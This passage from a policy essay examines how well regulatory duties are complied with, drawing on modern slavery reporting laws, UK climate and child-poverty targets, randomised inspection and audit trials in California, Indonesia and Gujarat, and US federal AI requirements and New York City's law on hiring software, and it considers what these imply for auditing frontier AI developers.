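These are estimates because the government had no public list of the companies covered. The reviewers recommended that it create one. Without a list, officials can't look for missing statements, and a company that publishes nothing may be in breach or may be too small to be covered. Norway's company register didn't have this problem because it recorded every company's legal form and the names of its directors.

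Compliance was much better with a different British reporting duty. Since 2017, employers with 250 or more staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay on a government website by a fixed date. About 1,500 missed the first deadline in April 2018. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the duty, wrote to them and threatened legal action, and by August it said that every employer it believed to be covered had reported. Pay-gap figures are easier to produce than an account of a supply chain, which explains some of the difference. But anyone with a list of the organisations covered and a deadline could spot a missing statement equally easily under either law.

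Public scrutiny also affects compliance. When the Financial Reporting Council, the Anti-Slavery Commissioner and Lancaster University examined 100 large companies in 2022, only about one in ten had no modern slavery statement. Investors and journalists read the websites of large, well-known companies, but not those of most of the thousands of smaller ones. Frontier AI developers are more like the large companies, so most will probably publish whatever the law requires, at least while the public is interested.

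The law firm Pinsent Masons notes the criticism that many businesses publish generic statements that hardly change from year to year, and that some describe their policies on checking suppliers without reporting what the checks found. Edelman found the same kind of symbolic compliance among American employers.

### Australia's clearer duty

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 fixed several drafting problems in the British act. It applies to organisations with yearly revenue of at least A$100 million, requires their statements to cover set topics, gives them six months after the end of the financial year to report, and puts every statement on a public register. Like the British act, it began without fines. The minister can ask an organisation to explain a failure to comply and can publish its name.

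*Paper Promises?* (2022), a study by a group of Australian universities and human rights organisations, examined the first statements from 102 companies in sectors with known risks, such as rubber gloves and seafood. It found that 77 per cent had not covered every compulsory topic and that about half had missed obvious risks in their own supply chains. The group's second study, of 92 companies, found that 66 per cent still left out something compulsory and that more than half of the promises in companies' first statements were unfulfilled.

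The improvement from one round to the next fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that clear rules and time to learn can raise compliance without threats. But it was modest, and these were rich organisations with a list of headings to follow. In his official review of the act in 2023, John McMillan found no hard evidence that it had yet changed the lives of people in modern slavery. He recommended penalties and a duty on companies to have a working system for checking their suppliers.

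Neither the British act, which was vague, nor the Australian act, which was precise, included penalties. Official reviewers in both countries asked for them within a few years.

### Eleven years to add a fine

British ministers accepted the case for fines long before they acted on it. In January 2021 the government announced that it would introduce financial penalties, as a later ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament confirms. The 2022 Queen's Speech mentioned a draft bill, but it never reached Parliament. In October 2024 a House of Lords committee again called for enforcement. According to Foot Anstey's *Modern Slavery Act*, the committee also called for a list of compulsory topics and compulsory use of the government's registry.

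The government finally included penalties in the Immigration and Asylum Bill, introduced on 30 June 2026. The bill would make six topics compulsory, require publication within six months of the financial year's end and extend the duty to public authorities. The maximum fine would be £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined £20 million. A committee of MPs is examining the bill and should report by 3 November, according to Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*.

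A fine of that size is far more than a statement costs to write, so nearly every company that expects to be caught without one should publish one. The fine's effect on forced labour is less certain, because a company could still comply by stating that it has no policy on a topic and explaining why. Travers Smith also points out that the bill leaves later regulations to set who will impose the fines and what will trigger them, and that it could be years before a minister brings the new duties into force. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026) welcomes the changes but calls for them to go further. Australia has announced plans to make it a criminal offence for large companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains.

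### A climate law and a child poverty law

The UK passed two laws within eighteen months of each other that bound the government to long-term targets. The Climate Change Act 2008 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. The Child Poverty Act 2010 required the government to bring four measures of child poverty below set levels by 2020, including the share of children in households with less than 60 per cent of the median income, which had to fall below 10 per cent.

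Both laws created an independent commission, required regular plans and had ministers report to Parliament. Neither let anyone fine a minister for missing a target. Both passed under a Labour government with little open opposition from the Conservatives, who then led the government from 2010 to 2024.

In 2016 the UK Parliament removed all four targets from the Child Poverty Act and renamed it the Life Chances Act. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the climate target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. Both laws had set up a commission and required reports, so those features alone can't explain the difference.

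One possible reason is that the Climate Change Committee had more power. It recommends each five-year limit on emissions, or carbon budget, about twelve years ahead. It reports on progress every summer, and the government must reply by mid-October. A minister can change a budget that Parliament has approved only if circumstances have changed significantly, and must first ask for the committee's advice. When the Treasury wanted to loosen the budget for 2023 to 2027, the committee advised that nothing significant had changed, and in 2014 the government left the budget as it was.

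The child poverty commission was weak from the start. The new government published its first strategy in 2011 without setting up the commission. The High Court ruled the next year that this was unlawful but left the strategy in place. By then Parliament had replaced the planned body with one that also covered social mobility and had no formal role in preparing the strategy.

The child poverty targets were also more awkward for the government. In the mid-2010s between 17 and 19 per cent of children were below the main income line, against a target of under 10 per cent, and the deadline was a few years away. The quickest way to close the gap was to spend more on benefits, which ministers were cutting. The climate target was 35 years away, and the country was meeting its early carbon budgets, helped by the recession and the closure of coal power stations, so a government could keep the climate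 law without giving up anything it badly wanted.

This fits Kydland and Prescott's theory, which predicts that a law should be formally weakened shortly before a deadline that the people bound by it are going to miss. The climate law also had powerful supporters. Wind-farm companies and their investors had put money into projects that depended on it, whereas the main beneficiaries of the poverty law were too young to vote.

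It is hard to say which reason mattered most, because they all favoured the same outcome. Scotland offers a partial test. In 2017 its parliament wrote similar poverty targets into law, with a 2030 deadline, interim targets and yearly reports. The Scottish government missed the interim target for relative poverty in 2023–24 but kept the law. A missed target therefore doesn't always lead to repeal if the governing party still wants the commitment.

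### Climate laws under pressure since 2025

The UK Climate Change Act is less secure than it looked in 2019. The main parties' agreement had protected it for seventeen years, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. Both parties are in opposition, so the act remains in force.

New Zealand's Zero Carbon Act of 2019, which passed by 119 votes to one, borrowed much of the British design, including an independent Climate Change Commission and a series of emissions budgets. It required methane emissions, most of which come from livestock, to fall by between 24 and 47 per cent by 2050. In its first review of the target, the commission recommended raising the lower figure to 35 per cent, but the government rejected the advice. In November 2025 ministers announced that the commission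 would stop advising on the government's plans for reducing emissions, and in December parliament lowered the methane target to between 14 and 24 per cent.

New Zealand's commission reviewed the target on time, published its reasoning and recommended more action, but a parliamentary majority voted for less. The near-unanimous vote for the act in 2019 didn't prevent this. National, which led the government in 2025, had voted for the act while in opposition, and farmers are an important part of its support.

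### Whether reporting protects a law from repeal

All three framework laws included reporting and independent commissions. The British Parliament strengthened the climate target but removed the child poverty targets, and New Zealand's Parliament cut the methane target. Reporting alone is therefore not enough to protect a law. The three laws might have fared worse without it, but no comparable law without reporting is available to check this.

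Reporting seems better at preventing quiet neglect. In 2022 and again in 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the British government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, partly because ministers had not told Parliament in enough detail how the policies would together meet those budgets. Ministers had to write new plans. Without the duties to plan and report, the campaigners would have had much less to challenge in court.

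Public reporting on a neglected target can make a government more likely to weaken the law itself. A government that can quietly ignore a target has little reason to repeal it. If a commission announces every year that the government is going to miss the target, ministers can do more to meet it, accept the embarrassment or change the law. The British government changed the law on child poverty after its commission warned that the 2020 targets were out of reach.

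By contrast, no government tried in eleven years to repeal Section 54, which requires modern slavery statements. It cost companies little and only occasionally embarrassed the government. Spain's board target survived for a similar length of time even though most companies were missing it. A law's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works, and a law may come under attack because it has started to burden someone.

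The evidence on sanctions is more consistent. Companies responded quickly to board quotas in Norway and France, and to pay-gap reporting in Britain, when a breach was easy to see and a known body could act on it. Spain's act and both modern slavery laws had no usable penalty and left large gaps. The main exception is Britain's voluntary target for boards, which applied to about a hundred famous companies under a threat of legislation.

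These penalties were aimed at companies, but parliaments voted to remove the poverty and methane targets, and a fine can't deter a majority that is free to change the law. Opponents can sometimes save part of a law. When the British government removed the child poverty targets in 2016, the House of Lords made it keep publishing the income figures every year. Voters can still see how many children are poor, although no minister for the UK as a whole has a legal duty to reduce the number.

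## Randomised trials of inspection and auditing

Comparisons of laws can't fully separate the effect of a penalty from the political will behind it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by keeping the law the same and changing only how closely someone checks compliance. Suppose 400 factories face the same pollution limit, and a researcher tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it gets extra inspections. The two groups will be roughly alike in how careful their owners are and in other ways, including ones nobody thought to measure. If the factories with extra inspections then pollute less, the inspections are very likely the reason.

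Researchers have used random selection to study workplace inspections in California, audits of village roads in Indonesia, and pollution audits and inspections in Gujarat, India.

### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety inspectors choose some firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries using workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006.

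After a random inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 per cent and the cost of claims by 26 per cent. The researchers found no effect on the firms' sales, employment, credit ratings or survival.

Inspectors chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list they drew from and had to select similar uninspected firms themselves for comparison. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as "moderate". Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but a study of 409 inspected firms can support such a figure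 only by extrapolation.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that had also allocated some inspections at random. They estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9 per cent over the next five years, so the benefit does not seem to be limited to California.

### A certain audit in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages in Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a grant from a national programme, usually around $8,800. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After winning their grants but before starting to build, 283 of the villages learned that they were certain to be audited.

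Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the villages' own accounts. When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to measure the sand, rocks and gravel. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

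About 28 per cent of road spending was missing in villages with the usual low chance of an audit, compared with 19 per cent in villages that expected one. Olken's different calculations put the reduction at about eight percentage points on average, but the estimate is imprecise. For roads alone, the 95 per cent range runs from about zero to 17 points.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audits themselves. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that auditors had already visited once did no better than villages still waiting for a first visit.

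Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because punishment was much less likely than the audit. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages. Most were procedural failures, such as missing receipts or irregular tenders, which didn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6 per cent of spending went missing there.

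The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another, although they may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. He still estimated that each audit produced a net benefit of about $245, counting corrupt officials' lost income as a cost.

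Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to explain their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their pay, whereas nobody in particular lost out when a road contained too little gravel. This supports the earlier point that complaints work best when a breach hurts someone who notices it.

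Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more favourable view of monitoring by villagers. They found that the invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people monitor officials less when they think the government is already doing it. If that is right, a legislature can't assume that having both inspectors and whistleblowers will bring the full benefits of each.

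### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The villages in Indonesia had government auditors, but many laws let a company hire its own. Since 1996, a court order in Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator.

On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

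But hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants typically paid about $480, which was still well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They made four changes to the auditing arrangement for 233 plants and left the other 240 under the old rules.

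First, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to accept. Plants could no longer look for a lenient auditor, and auditors gained nothing from a reputation for leniency.

They also paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per plant from a central pool. The fee was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, and it didn't depend on what the auditor reported.

The third change was to check the auditors. Engineers from independent colleges visited a random 20 per cent of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and repeated the auditors' measurements in the same places. The auditors knew this might happen, but not where or when.

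In the second year, the researchers added a reward for accuracy without changing the average fee. They ranked the auditors by how closely their readings matched those of the engineers. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers made unannounced visits to plants in both groups. The results for dust from boiler chimneys show that the old system worked badly. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

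| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned and paid the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced such readings by about 80 per cent.

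In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These same firms reported violations more often when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

Plants whose auditors told the truth also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, where a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

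The penalties explain why. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator ordered the plant's utilities disconnected or threatened to close it in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore far riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

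The pollution estimate is less secure than the honesty estimate because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank by a third to nearly a half, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

The trial also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. With random checks alone, auditors would still have depended on the plants for their next contract.

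About 70 per cent of plants in the trial submitted an audit in a given year, and the reform had no clear effect on that share. Making audits honest does not ensure that companies file them, so someone also has to pursue the companies that don't.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Gujarat's plants already had qualified outside auditors, with limits on repeat business, and those auditors still filed false readings. A law that mandates outside audits, as Illinois's does for frontier developers, therefore needs to do more than require the auditor to be independent.

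### More inspections, but little less pollution

Gujarat's regulator also sent its own inspectors to plants, and in a second experiment the researchers increased the number of visits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covers 960 plants, some of which were also in the audit trial. The researchers assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the work.

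Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, so it could expect about three visits a year. The regulator's staff carried out these inspections but couldn't choose which plants in the group to visit.

The number of inspections more than doubled, and inspectors cited more than twice as many plants for violations. But compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The regulator didn't find extreme polluters or impose its costly penalties any more often than before.

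Inspections and citations both doubled, but chimney emissions changed little. A safety office that reported only those two figures, which measure its own activity, would have called this a great success.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. They built a mathematical model of these decisions and estimated that inspections the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In a 2014 version of the paper, they also estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

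These comparisons depend on the model because the trial had no group that received extra inspections at the regulator's discretion. But the American workplace research points in the same direction. Levine and his colleagues estimated that the federal agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most.

Poor targeting may be only part of the explanation. Random visits found many violations, but most were too small to lead to a serious penalty. If the regulator had fined plants in proportion to their excess pollution, the same visits might have had a larger effect. The trial doesn't test this, because it changed the number of inspections but not the penalties.

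The results of the two Gujarat trials are also hard to reconcile fully, because extra inspections and honest audits both give the regulator pollution readings. The audits may have helped more because they covered many pollutants in a standard form. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because the audit trial's pollution estimate depended heavily on a few plants.

### A few developers and very rare accidents

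These trials worked because the researchers had hundreds of similar sites and could measure the harm at each one. A trial of frontier AI developers would have neither advantage. If an office chose two of four developers at random to inspect, there would be only six possible pairs. Even if inspections had no effect, the inspected pair would turn out to be the two most careful companies one time in six, so the best possible result would still be weak evidence.

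Rare accidents make the problem worse. If ten developers each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and inspections halved that chance for five of them, there would be nearly a 50 per cent chance that neither group had a disaster in five years. The trial would then show no difference between the groups, even though inspections had halved the risk.

A more practical trial would measure something that happens often, such as whether a developer's reported test results are accurate. An office could select some of the tests at random and have a second team repeat them, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day.

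In other respects, checking AI audits would be harder. Gujarat's auditors and engineers measured the same chemicals with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for the plant. Two competent teams testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon might use different questions, spend different amounts of time and reach different conclusions, so a disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean that one team had lied. Accurate reports also don't guarantee safety, because the tests may miss the danger.

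A central pool carries over more easily, since a levy on developers could pay auditors chosen by a public office. Random assignment might be harder to carry over because few organisations may be able to audit a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms for a few hundred plants. Some of those organisations may also already work for the developer. Each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system and gain access to valuable secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, but longer assignments give the two sides more time to become friendly.

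Because there are few AI developers, an office doesn't have to guess which to visit, as it would with 20,000 plants, if it can visit every company. It would still have to decide which models, tests and records to examine, and the Gujarat results suggest leaving some of that choice to experienced inspectors. But an office with no record of past accidents would have much less to guide it than a pollution regulator has. Combining targeted and random checks would let inspectors follow their suspicions and also find out where they were wrong.

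None of the trials in Indonesia or Gujarat lasted long enough to show whether the checking would continue if interest or funding declined. Olken followed each village through a single road project, and the audit reform in Gujarat ran for two years with researchers closely involved. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the auditors might have begun to collude with them over a longer period.

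## Compliance counts under earlier AI laws

Researchers who study AI laws have usually had to measure compliance by counting public documents rather than through physical inspections. Such counts exist for several measures that bind American federal agencies and for a New York City law that binds employers. All of these are older than the frontier AI laws, so the agencies and employers have had time to comply.

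### Forty-five duties for federal agencies

The US government adopted three binding measures on AI in 2019 and 2020. A February 2019 executive order directed agencies to support AI research, share data and plan how they would regulate AI. A second order, in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list those uses. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month to give agencies guidance and build their expertise.

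The table breaks down by measure the 45 requirements that Lawrence and colleagues checked in late 2022.

| | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented by the deadline | Could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The whole numbers here are those that fit the percentages Lawrence and colleagues published for each measure. Their text gives 11 requirements as implemented, but also 27 per cent, which matches 12 out of 45. Their table appears to have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped, so the figures above follow the text. The verified share was therefore well below the "fewer than 40 per cent" in their headline.

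The completed duties included a plan for federal work on technical standards and a centre of AI expertise at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. Many of these were late. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late, and a report to the president on cloud computing for AI research was delayed by about as long.

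### Deadlines in the orders and in the act

Agencies met none of the four duties with deadlines in the AI in Government Act. Compliance with these duties should have been highest if deadlines make duties harder to ignore and statutes are stronger than executive orders.

The government's personnel office was supposed to send Congress a plan for a new AI job category by May 2021, then create the category and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed by July 2022. OMB was supposed to issue a memorandum on buying AI, preventing bias and promoting innovation by October 2021, and agencies had to publish plans for following it by April 2022. OMB missed its deadline, which left the agencies without a memorandum to base their plans on, so that requirement also went unmet.

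Under the two executive orders, by contrast, agencies carried out duties to produce a specific document by a set date more often than other duties. Part of this difference may come from how compliance was measured, since a report is easier to find than evidence that an agency considered AI in its budget planning. The comparison can't show whether agencies worked harder on these duties or whether their work was just easier to see.

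OMB's quicker response to a later executive order helps explain why the act did so badly. President Biden's October 2023 order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI, and OMB met the deadline in March 2024. In the act, Congress had called for guidance on much the same subjects by October 2021, a deadline OMB missed by more than two years.

OMB is part of the president's staff, and the president can dismiss its director. Congress can hold a hearing or withhold money, but the act attached no consequence to a missed date. The European studies of borrowing limits similarly found that governments kept deals between coalition partners more often than they followed statutes. Still, the act had only four dated duties, all of which depended on two offices. AI had also become a much bigger political subject by late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so the president's deadline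 drew far more public attention.

### Missing plans and inventories

Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at the plans for regulating AI and the inventories of AI uses that many agencies had to publish. For each document, they tried the web address where the agency was supposed to post it, ran a general web search, searched the agency's own site and checked the libraries on the government's AI website.

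Agencies' AI plans were due in May 2021. Eighteen months later, five of a possible 41 could be found. The missing ones included those of the Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, and the Department of Homeland Security. The best plan came from the Department of Health and Human Services. It listed 11 statutes that let the department regulate AI and four regulatory actions it intended to take. But the department had already been working on an AI strategy, and its drug regulator had an action plan for AI in medical devices. The duty to publish may have done little more than show which agency was already interested in AI.

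Inventories were due by March 2022. Since nobody had published a list of the agencies covered, Lawrence and colleagues started with 278 federal agencies and removed those the order exempted, such as the military and intelligence agencies. That left 220. They repeated the count for smaller groups of agencies, because a tiny commission might have no AI to report and a department might list its sub-agencies' uses in its own inventory.

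| Agencies examined | Number | No inventory found |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, counting sub-agencies separately | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Parent agencies only | 78 | 61 (78%) |
| All agencies with more than 400 staff | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 staff | 37 | 21 (57%) |

The failure rate is lower when small agencies are excluded, so some of the agencies that published no inventory probably had nothing to list. That can't be true of all of them, because nearly half of the agencies that an earlier study had found using machine learning also published none.

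A published inventory could still be inaccurate. The Department of Housing and Urban Development stated in its inventory that it had no AI uses, although the earlier study had found at least one. Lawrence and colleagues counted the department as compliant in their broad measures but non-compliant in the measure limited to known users of AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better access than outside researchers. It examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and found that some entries were incomplete or wrong. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for fully carrying out their AI duties. Ten of the 19 agreed with the recommendations at the time. By July 2025, agencies had acted on four of the 35, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*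 (2025). GAO can investigate and report, but it can't order an agency to comply.

### A better record under the 2023 order

Agencies did much better with the next round of duties. OMB's March 2024 guidance required them to appoint Chief AI Officers and to publish either a compliance plan or a written determination about their use of AI. When Stanford HAI checked the public record in October 2024, 86 per cent of the 35 largest agencies it examined had published a plan or determination, compared with the 12 per cent that had published the earlier AI plans.

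These percentages cover different groups, but that difference can't account for the whole improvement. The 12 per cent comes from a list of 41 agencies that included 19 independent regulators, some of them small. All five of the earlier plans came from the other 22 agencies, so even without the regulators the rate was only 23 per cent. In 2024, all 24 of the biggest agencies published their plans, 19 of them by the deadline and the rest within several weeks.

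The duty had become clearer. An agency could now comply by declaring in writing that it had no AI to govern, which made a missing document easier to interpret. The White House was also paying much more attention. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had acted on all 13 management and staffing requirements it selected from the 2023 order, all due by the end of March 2024. Because the clearer drafting and the political will arrived together, the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

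Smaller agencies still lagged. Of all 266 agencies that Stanford HAI examined, only 55 (about 21 per cent) had published a plan or determination, though a department's plan may have covered some of its sub-agencies.

The plans were also weaker than the publication rate suggests. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how they were putting the safeguards into practice. The other agencies may have had safeguards that they didn't describe, but outsiders couldn't check this from the plans.

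Most agencies also added the work to existing jobs. Of the Chief AI Officers whose names were public, 89 per cent already had another senior post, such as chief information officer. About two thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI money in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office, which would pay for one or two experienced specialists. (The Defense Department was the great exception, with a proposed budget of $435 million for its digital and AI office.)

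### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which also ended the duty on AI companies to report their safety tests. In April, OMB replaced the guidance on which agencies had based their compliance plans, and none of these changes required a vote in Congress.

Revocation almost immediately turned the counts of the order's implementation into a historical record. An agency that had finished every task on time was now in the same legal position as one that had done nothing. This is the quickest form of formal weakening, and no one studying compliance during 2024 could have predicted it from the compliance rate, which was rising.

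As of July 2025, GAO counted 94 AI requirements still in effect that applied across the federal government or affected all of it. They came from five statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Agencies had to list their AI uses every year, have a Chief AI Officer and publish an AI strategy by the end of September 2025. GAO described these requirements but didn't grade agencies on them, so the count doesn't measure compliance. Officials at OMB, which is responsible for much of the guidance and reviews agencies' lists of AI uses, declined to meet GAO's auditors for the study.

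GAO's count also can't show whether duties grew or shrank after the revocation, because it isn't comparable with Stanford HAI's count of 150 for the 2023 order. GAO left out requirements that were finished or applied to only one agency, while Stanford HAI counted every line that contained a task.

The federal record suggests a trade-off between speed and durability. The 2023 order produced faster results than the AI in Government Act, but it lasted fifteen months, while the act was still in force in 2025. The duty to publish inventories also survived, but this may not show that statutes last longer. Although Congress wrote the duty into law in December 2022, it first appeared in a 2020 order that Trump signed and later left in place, so he might have kept the inventories without the statute.

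### New York City's law on hiring software

No enforcement body had the power to punish federal agencies for missing a duty. New York City's Local Law 144 is enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which can seek fines from private employers. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions, and it took effect in July 2023 after the city had delayed it twice. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), an employer needs a "bias audit" from within the past year before using such a tool, and must notify candidates. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website.

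The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it recommends 40 out of every 100 men for interview and 30 out of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and still comply with it, although other anti-discrimination laws apply.

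For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3 per cent).

Those percentages are not compliance rates, because the law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other single factor, or use it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies could use identical software to score applicants. If one gives the score 60 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 30 per cent, with 40 per cent for an interview, only the first is covered. Each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and nobody outside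 can see how much weight a manager gives a score.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an investigator finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applied. They list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. It might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its software falls outside it. It could still be looking for an auditor in a very new industry. It could have an audit but be withholding it to avoid legal trouble, or have put it somewhere hard to find. Or it might send notices to candidates by email or post, which the law allows. An outside investigator couldn't tell which of these employers were breaking the law.

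The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used software covered by the law, which nobody knows. The 18 published audits would mean that half complied if 36 employers used it, but only one in ten if 180 did.

British officials also lack a list of the companies that must publish modern slavery statements, but they could in principle make one, because a company's turnover usually appears in its accounts. To make a list for New York, somebody would have to ask each employer what software it uses and how its managers treat the results.

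Employers can also move outside the law's scope. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some became wary of the software and stopped using it even without enforcement. They could then lawfully post no audit, and the missing audit would be an effect of the law. An employer could also post no audit if it kept the software and rewrote its hiring policy so that the score counted for slightly less, but that change would protect nobody.

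An employer can be fined up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 for a full year, and the law doesn't specify whether each job advert, applicant or piece of software counts as a separate violation. But publishing an audit with a poor result might help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, although software makers also have good reason to design their products to meet that threshold. With no information about the unpublished audits, Wright and colleagues could not determine whether the law had reduced discrimination.

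Illinois covers a wider range of AI uses than New York. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and draft state rules would apply whenever AI "influences or facilitates" such a decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers would find it harder to claim they fall outside that wording than outside New York's, but they would still decide for themselves whether to send a notice. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its hearing on the rules.

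### What state auditors found

Outsiders can't resolve null compliance, but a public body with investigative powers can ask employers directly. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

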